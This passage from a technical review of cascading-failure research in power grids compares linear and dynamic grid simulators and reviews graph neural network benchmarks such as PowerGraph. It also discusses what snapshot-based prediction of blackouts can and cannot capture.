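The IEEE working group on cascading failure and its counterpart at CIGRE, an international body for power engineers, have identified the mechanisms that a simulator might need to include. But Dai and colleagues found no clear consensus on the detailed modelling assumptions, which vary with the grid and its operating conditions.

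On the same 1,000 double outages, a linear steady-state simulator gave longer cascades than the dynamic one, as it also did in the comparison with COSMIC. One reason is that the linear simulator tripped all overloaded lines together (step 4), while the dynamic one tripped the most overloaded lines sooner. An early trip can prevent later ones, because generators adjust and relays cut demand before the other lines' timers run out. For example, when two overloaded lines lie one after the other on the same path, tripping either stops the flow through both, but a simulator that trips them together records two outages.

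The linear simulator predicted too many line outages. It also predicted too few small blackouts, because it could not simulate the brief swings in frequency that lead relays to disconnect customers.

The two simulators agreed better on how a cascade accelerates. To measure this, Dai and colleagues divided the average number of outages in each round by the average number in the round before. The dynamic simulator has no rounds, so they grouped outages less than a minute apart into "generations". In both simulators the ratio rose until about the sixth round or generation. Historical records also show early acceleration, which Dai and colleagues take as support for both simulators. Because they grouped outages differently in each simulator, only the upward trend can be compared directly.

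Song and colleagues simulated 1,200 random pairs of line outages on a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid. The largest loss of demand was 2,639 MW in a linear simulator and 24,602 MW in COSMIC. Much of that gap probably arises because COSMIC records a blackout of the affected network whenever its solver fails to find a solution, which happened in about 3% of runs. Losses of the largest size occurred in a similar share, 2.5%, of the COSMIC runs in this comparison. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their model may therefore exaggerate very large blackouts.

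COSMIC's results also depended on how customers' demand was assumed to respond to voltage. With the same grid and outages, the average loss was 644 MW when the demand at each bus fell with the voltage, as it does for a simple heater. When demand stayed constant, the average was 848 MW, about a third higher.

Researchers can rarely settle such differences by checking against a real event, because few blackouts have complete records. They usually compare statistics instead. Historical blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, and a simulator that reproduces this tail gains some credibility. But this is a weak test, because COSMIC and the linear simulator both produced heavy tails on the Polish grid yet predicted different line failures and different sizes for the largest blackout.

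### A billion double outages in Europe

Linear simulators are most useful for questions that need a very large number of cases and depend mainly on where power flows. Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, studied how the risk of cascades would change as Europe cuts its power system's carbon emissions. *Joule* published the study on 4 December 2026 as *Cascading failures and system splits in decarbonized European power systems*. They simulated about 1.1 billion double outages for each emissions level. At 53 seconds per case, a single desktop computer would have needed more than 1,800 years to simulate one level.

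One study reduced the European grid to 600 nodes and 1,042 connections and used an energy-system model to choose the cheapest mix of power plants and storage for each emissions level, keeping the transmission network fixed. For each three-hour period of a year, the model set the output of each plant so that the grid satisfied the N-1 rule. The simulator then removed two circuits. It recomputed the flows and removed all overloaded lines, repeating these two steps until the overloads stopped or the grid split.

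At the first split, the simulator stops and estimates which islands would survive. An island with too much or too little generation changes frequency at this initial rate:

rate of change of frequency = f₀ΔP / (2E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency of 50 Hz, ΔP is the difference between generation and demand, and E is the energy stored in spinning machines. Titz and colleagues count an island as fully blacked out if its frequency changes faster than 1 Hz per second, because automatic cuts in demand may then come too late.

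Under this rule, whether a power shortfall counts as a blackout depends heavily on the stored energy. In the scenario closest to today's grid, with emissions at 58% of their 1990 level, the stored energy in the whole system never falls below 367 gigawatt-seconds. With no emissions, it can fall to 180 gigawatt-seconds. A shortfall of 10 gigawatts would lower the frequency by 0.68 Hz per second in the first case and 1.39 Hz per second in the second, and only the second counts as a blackout. Wind and solar plants are also often far from the cities that use their power, so the grid carries more power over longer distances and its lines overload more easily.

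Without countermeasures, blackouts after a double outage were about ten times as common in the zero-emission grid as in the reference case. Blackouts that cut off more than 80% of demand were about a hundred times as common, though still rare. The simulated grid splits included several that have really happened, such as Italy's separation in 2003 and the division of the continental grid in 2006.

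Titz and colleagues tested two remedies for the most severe blackouts. Adding about 1,000 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, from specially controlled batteries or from spinning machines that generate no power, brought their frequency back to the reference level for roughly €1.1 billion a year. Reinforcing selected lines did the same for under €2.5 billion a year. However, the new line capacity has to stay in reserve, because if electricity traders used it, the lines would carry more long-distance power, which could make the splits worse. As In Touch with Science's *How a cleaner power grid could keep the lights on* (2026) notes, Europe would partly be paying for equipment and capacity that it rarely uses.

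These figures can be used to compare scenarios but not to predict how often blackouts will occur. The simulation assumes that two circuits have already failed and that every pair is equally likely to fail. It also holds generation constant during the cascade and ignores everything after the first split. The hard limit of 1 Hz per second probably also affects the results, since a modest loss of inertia can push many cases over it at once.

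*Wie das Stromnetz in Zukunft verlässlich bleibt* (Gandhi and Wolter, 2026) collects expert comments on the study. Gandhi calls the study a stress test of what would happen if Europe did nothing, because the model contains only today's grid. Gandhi adds that the model leaves out voltage problems, oscillations and protection equipment, all of which were decisive in the Iberian blackout of 2025. The simulation often separated Spain and Portugal from the rest of Europe because lines overloaded, while the real separation followed a surge in voltage.

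### Checking for overvoltage cascades

In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2026) developed a faster way to check for overvoltage cascades like the one in Iberia. Their method uses equations for the grid and its controls, so it needs no training examples. It takes the current state of the grid and a list of possible events, such as the loss of a solar plant, a sudden drop in its output or the disconnection of a large customer. For each event, it calculates how far the voltage would rise at every overvoltage relay within about a second, roughly the time the relays take to act.

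The method divides each voltage rise by the relay's margin, the gap between the present voltage and the voltage at which the relay responds. The relay starts its timer when these ratios add up to 1 or more. In the example of the three solar plants, the first trips at 435 kV and raises the voltage by 3 kV. The other two have margins of 2 and 5 kV, so their ratios are 1.5 and 0.6, and only the second plant's relay responds. Losing the second plant adds another 0.6 for the third, and the total of 1.2 makes its relay respond too.

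This method uses the same basic loop, but with voltage margins instead of line ratings. The set of affected plants can only grow, so the calculation always ends. The method calculates the sudden voltage jump exactly, then uses linear equations for the response of the voltage controls. This is quick because it avoids a full dynamic simulation of every event.

Albustami and Taha tested the method against full simulations of four grids, the largest a 2,224-bus model of Great Britain. They lowered demand and added wind and solar plants whose relays were close to tripping. Of 185 events, 55 caused at least one further plant to trip within a second. The method flagged all 55 and raised five false alarms. It certified 122 events as safe, and none of those caused a further trip within the second. Checking all of a grid's events took 9 to 42 times less computing time than simulating them.

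The method was much less accurate at predicting how far a cascade would spread. It wrongly predicted 264 plant trips across the four grids, 258 of them after the cascade's first step. It adds up the voltage rises as though they all peaked at the same time, which makes it conservative for judging safety but poor at predicting the final extent. On average, the predicted and simulated sets of tripped plants overlapped by 56%.

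The researchers then built a model of a 2,000-bus grid with conditions similar to those in Spain before the blackout. In the simulation, wind and solar output fell by 708 MW over 48 seconds. The first plant tripped after 15 seconds, and 14 more followed in under two seconds. About four seconds after the first trip, the region lost synchronism and separated from the rest of the grid. Repeating the run with one change at a time showed which conditions mattered.

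| Change to the simulated grid | Large plants tripped before separation | Time from first plant trip to separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,209 MW | 4.1 seconds |
| Wind and solar output stays constant | 0 | No separation |
| Plants actively control voltage | 0 | No separation |
| Something else absorbs the reactive power of tripped plants | 1,782 MW | 40 seconds |
| No surplus of reactive power at the start | 1,737 MW | 17.3 seconds |

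In these runs, replacing the lost absorption slowed the collapse by a factor of ten, which supports the explanation that each lost plant raised the voltage at the others. Before the fall in output, the method checked 74 possible events on this grid in 220 seconds. It flagged all 33 that caused further trips in full simulation, along with 11 that did not. The full simulations, with the same relays, took about three hours of computing time.

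The method can also search for a fast change in reactive power that would stop the cascade. On the first four test grids, 60 events threatened another relay. The method found such a change for 34 of them, and in simulation each change prevented all trips in the first second. In six of those cases on the British grid, however, plants tripped later because the voltage kept rising. Calculating the change over two seconds instead of one prevented these later trips but required up to twice as much reactive power. In most of the 26 events for which the method found no solution, the voltage jumped past a relay's setting before any equipment could respond.

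To use the method, an operator would need accurate data on each relay. With direct voltage measurements at the relays, the method could certify 110 of the 185 events even after allowing for measurement error. With measurements from the main transmission grid only, it could certify none. Uncertainty about the relay settings had almost as large an effect. On three of the four grids, an error range of just 1% of nominal voltage removed all but one of the safety certificates. Albustami and Taha have so far tested the method only against simulations built from the same grid models. The method also does not cover overloaded lines, so an operator would still need other tools for cascades like the one in 2003.

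## Predicting the outcome from a single snapshot

A learned model can skip the simulator's rounds altogether. In one-shot prediction, it takes a snapshot of the grid and a trigger, and estimates in a single calculation how the cascade will end:

ŷ = f(G, T)

G is the state of the grid just before the first outage, and T is the set of branches the trigger removes. The estimate ŷ should match the label y, the outcome a simulator reached after its last round. The label can be a class, such as whether any customers lost power, or a quantity, such as the demand not served. The model never receives the flows after the trigger, the order in which branches tripped, or the time between trips.

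In the earlier example, three parallel lines rated at 100, 110 and 130 MW carry 240 MW to a city. If the trigger is the loss of the 100-MW line, the input gives each remaining line's rating and earlier flow of 80 MW, along with the city's demand of 240 MW. Both lines eventually trip, so the label is 240 MW of demand not served. If the 110-MW line were rated at 125 MW instead, both remaining lines could carry 120 MW each, and the label would be zero. From enough examples like these, a model can learn to compare half the city's demand with the lower of the two ratings, without calculating a second round. The label is also the same whether lines trip at once or after a delay, so a cascade of two rounds and a cascade of four give identical training examples.

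A simulator with fixed rules always gives the same outcome for the same snapshot and trigger, so the model has an exact answer to learn. On a real grid, the outcome also depends on things a snapshot leaves out, such as how long each relay has been timing an overload.

### Early classifiers

Researchers first tried general-purpose classifiers. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin. A random forest trains many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and combines their predictions by majority vote. Sami and Naeini describe a support vector machine that sorted levels of demand into normal and potential blackout cases. Another study compared how well six methods, including support vector machines and random forests, predicted whether there would be no cascade, a small one or a large one. A third predicted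 the number of failed components from features of the network's shape, such as how many connections each node has. *Power Failure Cascade Prediction using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that researchers have also used support vector machines to estimate the size of a cascade.

These methods take a fixed list of numbers as input, so the classifier must learn from examples which lines affect each other, unless a researcher adds features that describe the connections. A graph neural network takes the connections directly as input. In 2021, *Predicting Cascading Failures in Power Systems using Graph Convolutional Networks* reported preliminary results in which such a network detected cascades on a simulated IEEE grid more accurately than the other methods tested.

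In *Geometric deep learning for online prediction of cascading failures in power grids*, Gjorgiev, Sansavini and Varbella (2023) used graph neural networks to predict whether an outage of one or more components would leave any demand unserved, the question that most later work has asked. Their graph network outperformed a feedforward network, an ordinary neural network with no built-in knowledge of the grid's connections. But they had no public dataset that other groups could use to check or improve the result, and they later built one with two colleagues.

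### The PowerGraph data

Varbella and colleagues generated PowerGraph with the alternating-current simulator Cascades. In earlier work on the western North American grid, the simulator produced a distribution of blackout sizes consistent with historical records. Cascades trips overloaded branches and cuts demand where frequency or voltage is too low. It does not trip generators when voltage is too high, so the data contain no cascades like the one in Spain and Portugal.

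For each of four grids, the researchers drew 500 demand patterns from a yearly curve, with equal numbers from each season. They also drew random sets of one or more branch outages and simulated every pairing of a demand pattern with an outage set. Each pairing became one graph.

| Grid | Buses | Branches | Outage sets | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 24-bus | 24 | 38 | 43 | 21,500 |
| IEEE 39-bus | 39 | 46 | 56 | 28,000 |
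| IEEE 118-bus | 118 | 186 | 245 | 122,500 |
| UK | 29 | 99 | 128 | 64,000 |

Every bus has three features: its net active power (generation minus demand), its net apparent power (which combines active and reactive power) and its voltage magnitude. Every branch has four: active power flow, reactive power flow, reactance and rating. The triggering branches are deleted, so an input for the 118-bus grid contains 354 numbers for the buses and up to 740 for the remaining branches.

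The dataset supports three prediction tasks. The simplest has two classes, stable if the simulation ended with no demand unserved and unstable otherwise. The second has four classes because it also separates cases by whether any branches tripped after the trigger. The third is to predict the amount of demand not served, in megawatts.

The two-class labels do not separate cascades from other losses of supply. If the trigger removes the only line to a town, the town loses power without another branch tripping, and the case counts as unstable. Conversely, several branches can trip while the rest of the grid still supplies everyone. The outcome shares in the table come from *Flow-Attentional Graph Neural Networks* (Plettenberg, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), except the smallest, which comes from a count by Varbella and colleagues.

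| Grid | Demand lost, further trips | Demand lost, no further trips | Further trips, no demand lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-bus | 15.8% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 79.7% |
| 39-bus | 0.55% | 8.4% | 0.45% | 90.6% |
| 118-bus | 0.009% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 93.9% |
| UK | 3.5% | 0% | 3.8% | 92.7% |

On the 118-bus grid, only 11 of the 122,500 simulations produced a cascade that cut off customers. In around 6,100 others, the trigger directly caused a loss of demand. A model that separates stable from unstable cases on this grid is therefore detecting almost entirely direct losses. On the UK grid, by contrast, every unstable case involved further trips.

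The share of cascades in a dataset also depends on which cases researchers keep. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) uses the same 118-bus grid with linear power flow and always starts with two failures. All 30,000 of its scenarios are cascades, including 3,466 small ones and 3,123 very large ones. A model trained on this data can learn to predict how far a cascade will spread, but it can't learn whether one will start because it sees no cases without a cascade.

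PowerGraph also includes a mask for each cascade that cut off customers, meant as the correct explanation of the outcome. The mask has one entry per branch, 1 if the branch tripped after the trigger and 0 if it did not. It does not record the order of the trips, so it is the same whether lines 4, 9 and 12 tripped in that order or line 12 tripped first. The average cascade in the masks has between 2.4 and 6.8 trips, depending on the grid, and the longest has ten. The raw files list the trips in sequence, and Varbella and colleagues plan to build a temporal dataset from them. The benchmark models use neither the sequence nor the mask as input.

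### Scores in the 2024 benchmark

Varbella and colleagues compared four kinds of graph neural network, which differ mainly in how they combine information from a bus's neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) uses fixed weights that depend on how many neighbours each bus has, and does not use the branch features. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The version of the graph isomorphism network (GIN) used here adds the branch features to each neighbour's description and sums the results. A graph transformer also learns its weights, but uses a more flexible comparison between a bus and its neighbour.

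The table gives the best balanced accuracy on each grid. With four classes, balanced accuracy is the average recall over the classes.

| Grid | Best model, two classes | Balanced accuracy | Best model, four classes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-bus | Transformer | 98.3% | Transformer | 98.3% |
| 39-bus | Transformer | 98.8% | Transformer | 97.7% |
| 118-bus | GIN | 99.8% | GIN | 99.6% |
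| UK | GIN | 99.5% | GIN | 98.5% |

GCN did poorly in most cases, which the researchers attribute to the missing branch features. This is plausible because a model without line ratings and flows cannot distinguish a line near capacity from an idle one.

The 99.6% four-class score on the 118-bus grid is very weak evidence about how well the model identifies cascades that cut off customers. The dataset contains only 11 of them, and the researchers kept a tenth of the graphs for testing, so the test set would contain about one. A model that missed that one case and got everything else right would score 75%, and a test set with no such case would not measure this ability at all. The 24-bus and UK scores are better evidence because those datasets contain 3,416 and 2,236 such cascades.

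Predicting the amount of demand lost was much harder. R-squared was at most 0.43 on the 24-bus grid and below 0.26 on the other three. At 0.43, the root-mean-square error is about three quarters of what it would be if the model always predicted the average. The mean squared error was only about three millionths on the 118-bus grid, but a model that always predicted zero would also have a small error there, because nearly all the correct answers are zero. The models may have done best on the 24-bus grid because it has the largest share of cases with some loss, about 20%.

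Varbella and colleagues also used the masks to check what the models had learned. They applied explanation methods, which try to identify the parts of an input that led to a prediction, and tested whether these methods picked out the branches that actually tripped. The best one, GSAT, did so with a balanced accuracy of about 0.9 on the 24-bus grid and nearly 0.8 on the UK grid. No method succeeded on the other two grids.

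The researchers also removed the tripped branches from the input. The prediction changed only slightly on the UK grid and hardly at all on the 39-bus and 118-bus grids. The 118-bus result means little because it comes from only 11 cases, but the other two suggest that a model can predict the outcome correctly without relying on the branches that carry the cascade. An operator could not simply use such a model to find out which line to relieve.

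### Later scores on the same data

Plettenberg and colleagues repeated the four-class task in 2025 and changed how attention works. In an ordinary attention network, each bus sets the weights of its incoming messages so that they add up to 1. A bus with three neighbours can then send its full description to all three, as if one stream of power could arrive undivided at three places. Their "flow attention" makes the weights of the outgoing messages add up to 1 instead:

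βᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖⱼ)

Here eᵢⱼ is a learned score for the message from bus j to bus i, and the sum runs over all buses k that receive messages from j. If bus j has three neighbours with equal scores, each receives a third of the message. This split follows the rule that the power flowing into a connection point must equal the power flowing out. The table shows the models' average balanced accuracy over five training runs. GATv2 is a revised version of GAT.

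| Model | 24-bus | 39-bus | 118-bus | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.4% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 88.4% |
| GIN | 98.0% | 95.2% | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| GAT | 90.8% | 90.9% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| GATv2 | 91.9% | 87.8% | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| GATv2 with flow attention | 96.1% | 95.9% | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Transformer | 97.3% | 90.7% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Transformer with flow attention | 98.7% | 96.0% | 98.8% | 97.1% |

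Flow attention helped most where the ordinary version was weakest, but the best result exceeded the 2024 score only on the 24-bus grid, by less than half a percentage point. The two studies divided the data differently, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Graph neural networks may not be necessary for this task at all. Anwar (2026), in *Physics-Aware Random Walk Fingerprints for Scalable Power Grid Graph Classification*, returned to the support vector machine and gave it better features. The method assigns each branch a weight based on one physical quantity, such as its flow or how close it is to its rating. It puts the weights in a table A, with a row and a column for each bus, and rescales it:

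T = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

D holds the total weight of the branches at each bus. The τ-th power of T gives the strength of all τ-step paths between any two buses. The method averages these strengths within and between groups of buses, repeats this for several physical quantities, and passes the results to the classifier as one list.

In the two-class task, the version that also includes bus features had a balanced accuracy of 99.2% on the 24-bus grid, 98.0% on the 39-bus grid and 99.3% on the UK grid. The best graph neural network in the same tests, a transformer, reached 98.8%, 97.8% and 99.6%. Anwar did not test the 118-bus grid. With only 1,000 graphs from the 24-bus grid, the support vector machine still reached about 94%, compared with 88% for the transformer, so it may suit grids whose simulations take a lot of computing time.

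Anwar's tests also show that, in this dataset, the loading of the branches before the trigger largely determines whether customers lose power. Using only the wiring, the classifier scored 67% on the 24-bus grid, 72% on the 39-bus grid and 51% on the UK grid, where a random guess would score 50%. Weighting the 24-bus branches by reactance, which does not change with demand, barely helped. Weighting them by how much of their capacity was in use raised the score to 99%.

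The two methods differed more in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the unstable class, than in balanced accuracy. On the 39-bus grid, the support vector machine had an F1 of 96.9% and the transformer 91.0%, while their balanced accuracies were 0.3 percentage points apart.

### Predicting where demand will be lost

A single label for the whole grid does not show an operator which areas are at risk. In *Prediction of Cascading Failure Size Using a Graph Neural Network*, Chen, Guo and colleagues present DW-GNN, a 2026 model that instead makes a prediction for every bus. They used the 7,500 heavy-demand scenarios in PowerCascade, a different dataset of cascades simulated on a 140-bus model of the grid in northeastern North America.

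PowerCascade records the state of the grid at each step of a simulated cascade. DW-GNN uses the state at one step to predict whether the demand served at each bus will change by less than 5 MW, by 5 to 40 MW, or by more than 40 MW in the next step. Although it works from a single snapshot, it is not strictly a one-shot model because it does not predict the final outcome.

About 78% of the examples fall in the least severe class and only 2.8% in the most severe. To stop the model from ignoring the rare classes, Chen and colleagues gave errors on them more weight in training and adjusted the weights as the model improved. They also split the decision between a coarse classifier and a fine one, which share what they learn about the grid.

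Each model's score is the sum of its accuracies on the three classes, for a maximum of 3. DW-GNN scored 2.13, an average of 71% per class. A random forest scored 1.72 and a decision tree 1.71. An ordinary graph attention network scored exactly 1.00, and exactly 0.25 on a second measure that weights the classes differently. A model that predicts the smallest change at every bus would get the same two scores. An ordinary GCN did almost the same. These two graph networks scored lower than the simpler methods, probably because they had no correction for the uneven class sizes.

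These scores are not directly comparable with PowerGraph's, since the grid, simulator and target all differ. Still, 71% per class is far below the 96 to 99% that the best models reach on a single label for the whole grid. PowerGraph's weak regression results also suggest that the size of a loss is harder to predict than whether one occurs.

### Ranking triggers before anything fails

One-shot prediction is most useful while the grid is still intact. There is no sequence of failures to observe yet, and the operator needs to know which of many possible triggers would do the most damage. Before the 2011 blackout, the Imperial Irrigation District's software made a simple assessment of this kind for the loss of a single transformer. A one-shot model can predict the damage from whole cascades, and for many more triggers.

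A typical PowerGraph model, with three rounds of message passing and 32 numbers per bus, needs roughly 1.6 million multiplications to assess one trigger on the 118-bus grid. At a billion multiplications per second, that takes less than two milliseconds, and all 17,205 pairs of branches take about half a minute. A linear simulator that needs a hundredth of a second per case would take three minutes, so the model saves little time by comparison. It saves far more compared with a dynamic simulator. At the 53 seconds per case that Dai and colleagues measured on a 200-bus grid, checking every pair would take more than ten days on one computer.

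An operator could combine the two by using the model to select which cases to simulate in detail. Suppose that 172 of the 17,205 pairs, or 1%, are dangerous, and that the model has a recall and a specificity of 0.98. It flags 169 of the dangerous pairs and 341 harmless ones. Simulating these 510 cases takes about four and a half minutes on 100 processors, compared with two and a half hours for all the pairs, so the results would be ready before the pattern of demand had changed much. The false alarms only add computing time, because the simulations show that they are harmless. The three dangerous pairs that the model missed are never simulated, so recall matters more than precision for this purpose.

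Varbella and colleagues see similar uses for their models, as an early warning for operators and as a substitute that needs less computation than the simulator in studies with very large numbers of cases. The data requirements are modest. The inputs are flows, voltages, ratings and connections, which control rooms already estimate or have on file. A one-shot model needs no record of when each relay acted, and researchers can simulate as many labels as their computing resources allow.

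PowerGraph does not test this use directly. Its data for the 118-bus grid contain 245 outage sets, which cover at most 1.4% of the possible pairs. Because each set appears with 500 demand patterns, an ordinary random split puts the same outages and the same demand patterns in both the training and the test data. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026), which compares its own model with the PowerGraph benchmark, keeps each operating condition entirely in one part of the data. This removes the overlap in demand patterns but not in outages. To rank every pair, a model would also have to be accurate on outages absent from its training data, which high scores on familiar outages do not demonstrate.

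## What a snapshot leaves out

A common objection to one-shot prediction is that it ignores time. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids*, which presents a model called PI-GN-JODE, raises it against most earlier graph neural networks for cascades. The objection combines three claims that need separate tests:

- The label claim: a model cannot learn the order of failures from labels that record only the end state.
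- The state claim: two identical snapshots can have different futures.
- The decision claim: a predicted outcome without timing does not tell an operator when or where to act.

The label claim is true by construction. The state claim is true for a real grid but not for a simple simulator. The decision claim holds mainly after a cascade has begun, and only while there is still time to act.

### Labels that record only the end state

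An end-state label such as PowerGraph's mask is the same whatever order the lines trip in. Ten lines, for example, could trip in more than 3.6 million orders and produce the same label. Training adjusts a model only by comparing its output with the label, so it does not push the model towards the true order over any other.

Patterns across many cases can suggest the order in which lines trip, but they cannot confirm it. If line 9 never trips without line 4, but line 4 sometimes trips alone, line 4 may seem likely to trip first. The labels would look the same if line 9 tripped first and always brought down line 4. Predicted probabilities don't show the order either. In the three-line corridor, losing the 100-MW line at a transfer of 240 MW always brings down both of the others, so a good model gives each a probability of 1, although the 110-MW line trips first.

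A model with the power flow equations built in could compute an order of failures, but it would derive that order from the equations, not from the labels.

This limit does not worsen predictions of the final outcome, and removing it takes little extra work because a simulator has to compute the order of failures anyway. The raw PowerGraph files already contain this order, though without times in seconds.

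### When a snapshot is enough

For the state claim, let x stand for the snapshot and the trigger together, and y for the outcome. One-shot prediction assumes that

y = f(x)

A simulator without memory computes each new state of the grid from the present one alone. If it also makes no random choices, the starting state determines every later state. Two identical snapshots with the same trigger therefore lead to the same cascade, however many rounds it lasts. A one-shot model, which predicts the outcome directly from the snapshot and trigger, may still predict badly because the relationship between them is hard to learn, but better models or more examples can fix that.

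PowerGraph's weak scores for predicting how much demand is lost seem to be partly a problem of this kind. On the 24-bus data, the best model in the original benchmark had a mean squared error of about 0.0008. PI-GN-JODE, also predicting in one shot from a snapshot, later reached 0.0003. On a separate set of simulated cascades on the 118-bus grid, PI-GN-JODE had an R-squared of 0.951 for the share of demand not served, and its one-shot version outscored its step-by-step version on nearly every measure.

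A dataset can still leave out variables that the simulator uses. PowerGraph gives only the net of generation and demand at each bus. A bus with 100 MW of each has the same net power as a bus with neither, but only the first has customers who could lose power. On a single fixed grid, a model can partly make up for this by learning which buses have customers.

The simulator that generated PI-GN-JODE's data delays some trips by two or three rounds, so it has to count how long each line has been under stress. Every simulation starts with these counts at zero, so the snapshot before the cascade still determines the outcome. A snapshot of the flows taken mid-cascade may not, because it omits the counts. In the corridor with a two-round delay, the flows are the same before rounds 1 and 2, but the 110-MW line trips only in round 2. A model that predicts the next failure from the flows alone must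 be wrong in one of the two rounds.

The corridor is eventually lost from either round, so the final outcome is the same. But a hidden timer changes the outcome when it determines which of two relays acts first. In the nine-bus simulation by Song and colleagues, one relay cut off customers, which raised the voltage at a neighbouring bus before the timer there ran out. If the neighbour's timer had started first, different customers might have lost power.

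### Hidden state and later actions

On a real grid, the outcome depends on more than the snapshot and the trigger:

y = f(x, h, u)

Here h is the hidden state, which is everything about the grid at that instant that affects the future but is missing from the snapshot, and u is the operators' later actions. Chance can be included in h as a random draw whose result nobody can observe in advance.

The snapshots in PowerGraph cover only power-flow quantities and fixed data such as ratings. COSMIC tracks generator speeds and relay timers as well, so these are part of h. Song and colleagues also allow for external events, including weather and manual operations, which belong in u.

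A timed version of the corridor, with the same heating assumptions as before, shows how h and u change the outcome. The 100-MW line fails at minute 0. If nobody acts, the 110-MW line trips after about 12.5 minutes, the last line trips soon after, and the city loses all 240 MW.

Suppose instead that operators cut the transfer to 200 MW after ten minutes. Each line then carries 100 MW, less than either rating, and the cascade stops. The city loses 40 MW. The snapshot and the trigger were the same in both cases, and only u was different.

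Now suppose the corridor had been carrying 285 MW, or 95 MW per line, until just before the snapshot. The snapshot again shows 80 MW on each line, but the conductors are still hot from the earlier load. The 110-MW line trips after about 8.5 minutes and the last line after about 9.6, so the same cut at ten minutes comes too late.

| Transfer until just before the snapshot | Operators cut it to 200 MW | 110-MW line trips | Demand not served |
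|---|---|---|---|
| 240 MW | After 10 minutes | Never | 40 MW |
| 240 MW | Never | After 12.5 minutes | 240 MW |
| 285 MW | After 5 minutes | Never | 40 MW |
| 285 MW | After 10 minutes | After 8.5 minutes | 240 MW |

A variable missing from the snapshot limits a prediction of the outcome only if it varies between cases with the same snapshot and changes the outcome. In this example, conductor temperature does not change the outcome on its own. If nobody acts, the city loses 240 MW whether the lines start warm or cool. Temperature matters because it determines how long the operators have to act.

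If a hidden relay fault trips the 130-MW line together with the first line, the 110-MW line must carry all 240 MW. Even if it starts cool, it trips after about 70 seconds, so a cut after five minutes no longer saves the corridor. Hidden faults can also delay a trip, as the mistaken relay setting on the Ramon transformer did in 2011. A prediction based on the intended setting would have placed that trip far too early.

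### What a model can still learn

When h and u vary and a model receives only x, the best it can do is predict an average over them. If the score is the mean squared error, the best possible prediction for each x is the mean of the outcomes that follow it, and the error that remains is

lowest possible mean squared error = average over x of Var(y | x)

where Var(y | x) is the variance of the outcome among cases with the same snapshot and trigger. Suppose operators cut the corridor's transfer in time in half of all cases. The best prediction is then 140 MW, an outcome that never happens, and it is wrong by 100 MW every time. More training data and larger models do not reduce this error.

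A model that outputs probabilities does better because it can give a 50% chance of losing the corridor, which is correct and may be useful. Prediction from a snapshot is therefore still possible when some of the grid's state is hidden, but the target becomes a risk instead of a single outcome.

*Temperature Overloads in Power Grids Under Uncertainty* (2016) uses mathematical analysis instead of a learned model to study overheating when power supply at some points on the grid varies at random. The aim is to identify which starting conditions keep the probability of an overload below a chosen target until the operator's next regular adjustment.

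*Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* simulates hidden state, chance and human action together. Overloaded lines heat up slowly, some lines fail at random, and damaged lines return to service after a random repair time. The simulated operator sometimes responds badly because data-collection equipment has failed or because the operator misjudges how serious the overloads are. In such a simulation, the same snapshot and trigger can lead to a range of outcomes.

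The datasets behind the high one-shot scores include little of this. The random steps Varbella and colleagues describe are the choices of demand patterns and triggers, which both come before the cascade. PI-GN-JODE's simulator trips lines by fixed rules, and its developers list hidden protection failures, operator actions and automatic protection schemes among its omissions. Scores on these datasets are good evidence that a model can learn f(x), but they cannot show how widely outcomes vary on a real grid when the snapshot is the same.

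### Fast swings that steady-state checks miss

Work on the dynamics of cascades is often cited as evidence that a snapshot leaves out part of the grid's state. When a line fails, generators speed up or slow down, and the flows on the other lines overshoot and swing for some seconds before settling at their new values. A steady-state check can miss a line that trips during the swing.

Schäfer, Witthaut and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids*, measured how much this matters. They treated each node of the grid as one rotating machine that obeys the swing equation:

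I × (rate of change of ωᵢ) = Pᵢ − γωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

At node i, ωᵢ is the difference between the machine's speed and the normal speed, θᵢ is the machine's angle and Pᵢ is supply minus demand. I is the machine's inertia, and γ is the damping that makes swings die out. Kᵢⱼ is the most power that the line between nodes i and j can transfer. In the main simulations, a line trips as soon as its flow exceeds a fixed share of Kᵢⱼ. This share is called the tolerance.

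Their smallest example has two generators, three consumers and seven lines, with a tolerance of 60%. They removed one line. In the new steady state, the flow on every remaining line was below its limit, so a conventional check found no further failures. In the dynamic simulation, a second line exceeded its limit about one second after the first failure and tripped. More lines then tripped until the whole grid was disconnected.

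They then used the layout of the Spanish transmission grid, with 98 nodes and 175 lines, and tried each line as the trigger. At a tolerance of 52%, an average of six lines failed in the dynamic simulation, compared with one in the steady-state analysis. The number of failures varied widely by trigger. One led to 14 failures within seven seconds, and another led to none. Under some settings, the worst triggers caused up to 85% of the grid's lines to fail.

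Real cascades can be this fast. Schäfer and colleagues point out that 33 high-voltage lines tripped within 80 seconds in the European blackout of 2006, 30 of them in the first 19 seconds. But their counts probably overstate the danger for lines whose limit is thermal, because a conductor takes minutes to overheat and a one-second surge barely warms it. The trip rule is more realistic for distance relays, which in 2003 responded to a power surge as if it were a short circuit. A tolerance of 52% is also close to the lowest at which the intact Spanish grid had no overloads, so the grid was heavily stressed from the start. At higher tolerances, fewer lines failed.

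The researchers also looked for a quick way to identify dangerous triggers. They noticed that a flow usually overshoots its new value by nearly as much as it has changed, which gives an estimate of the peak:

F(max) ≈ F(old) + 2 × (F(new) − F(old))

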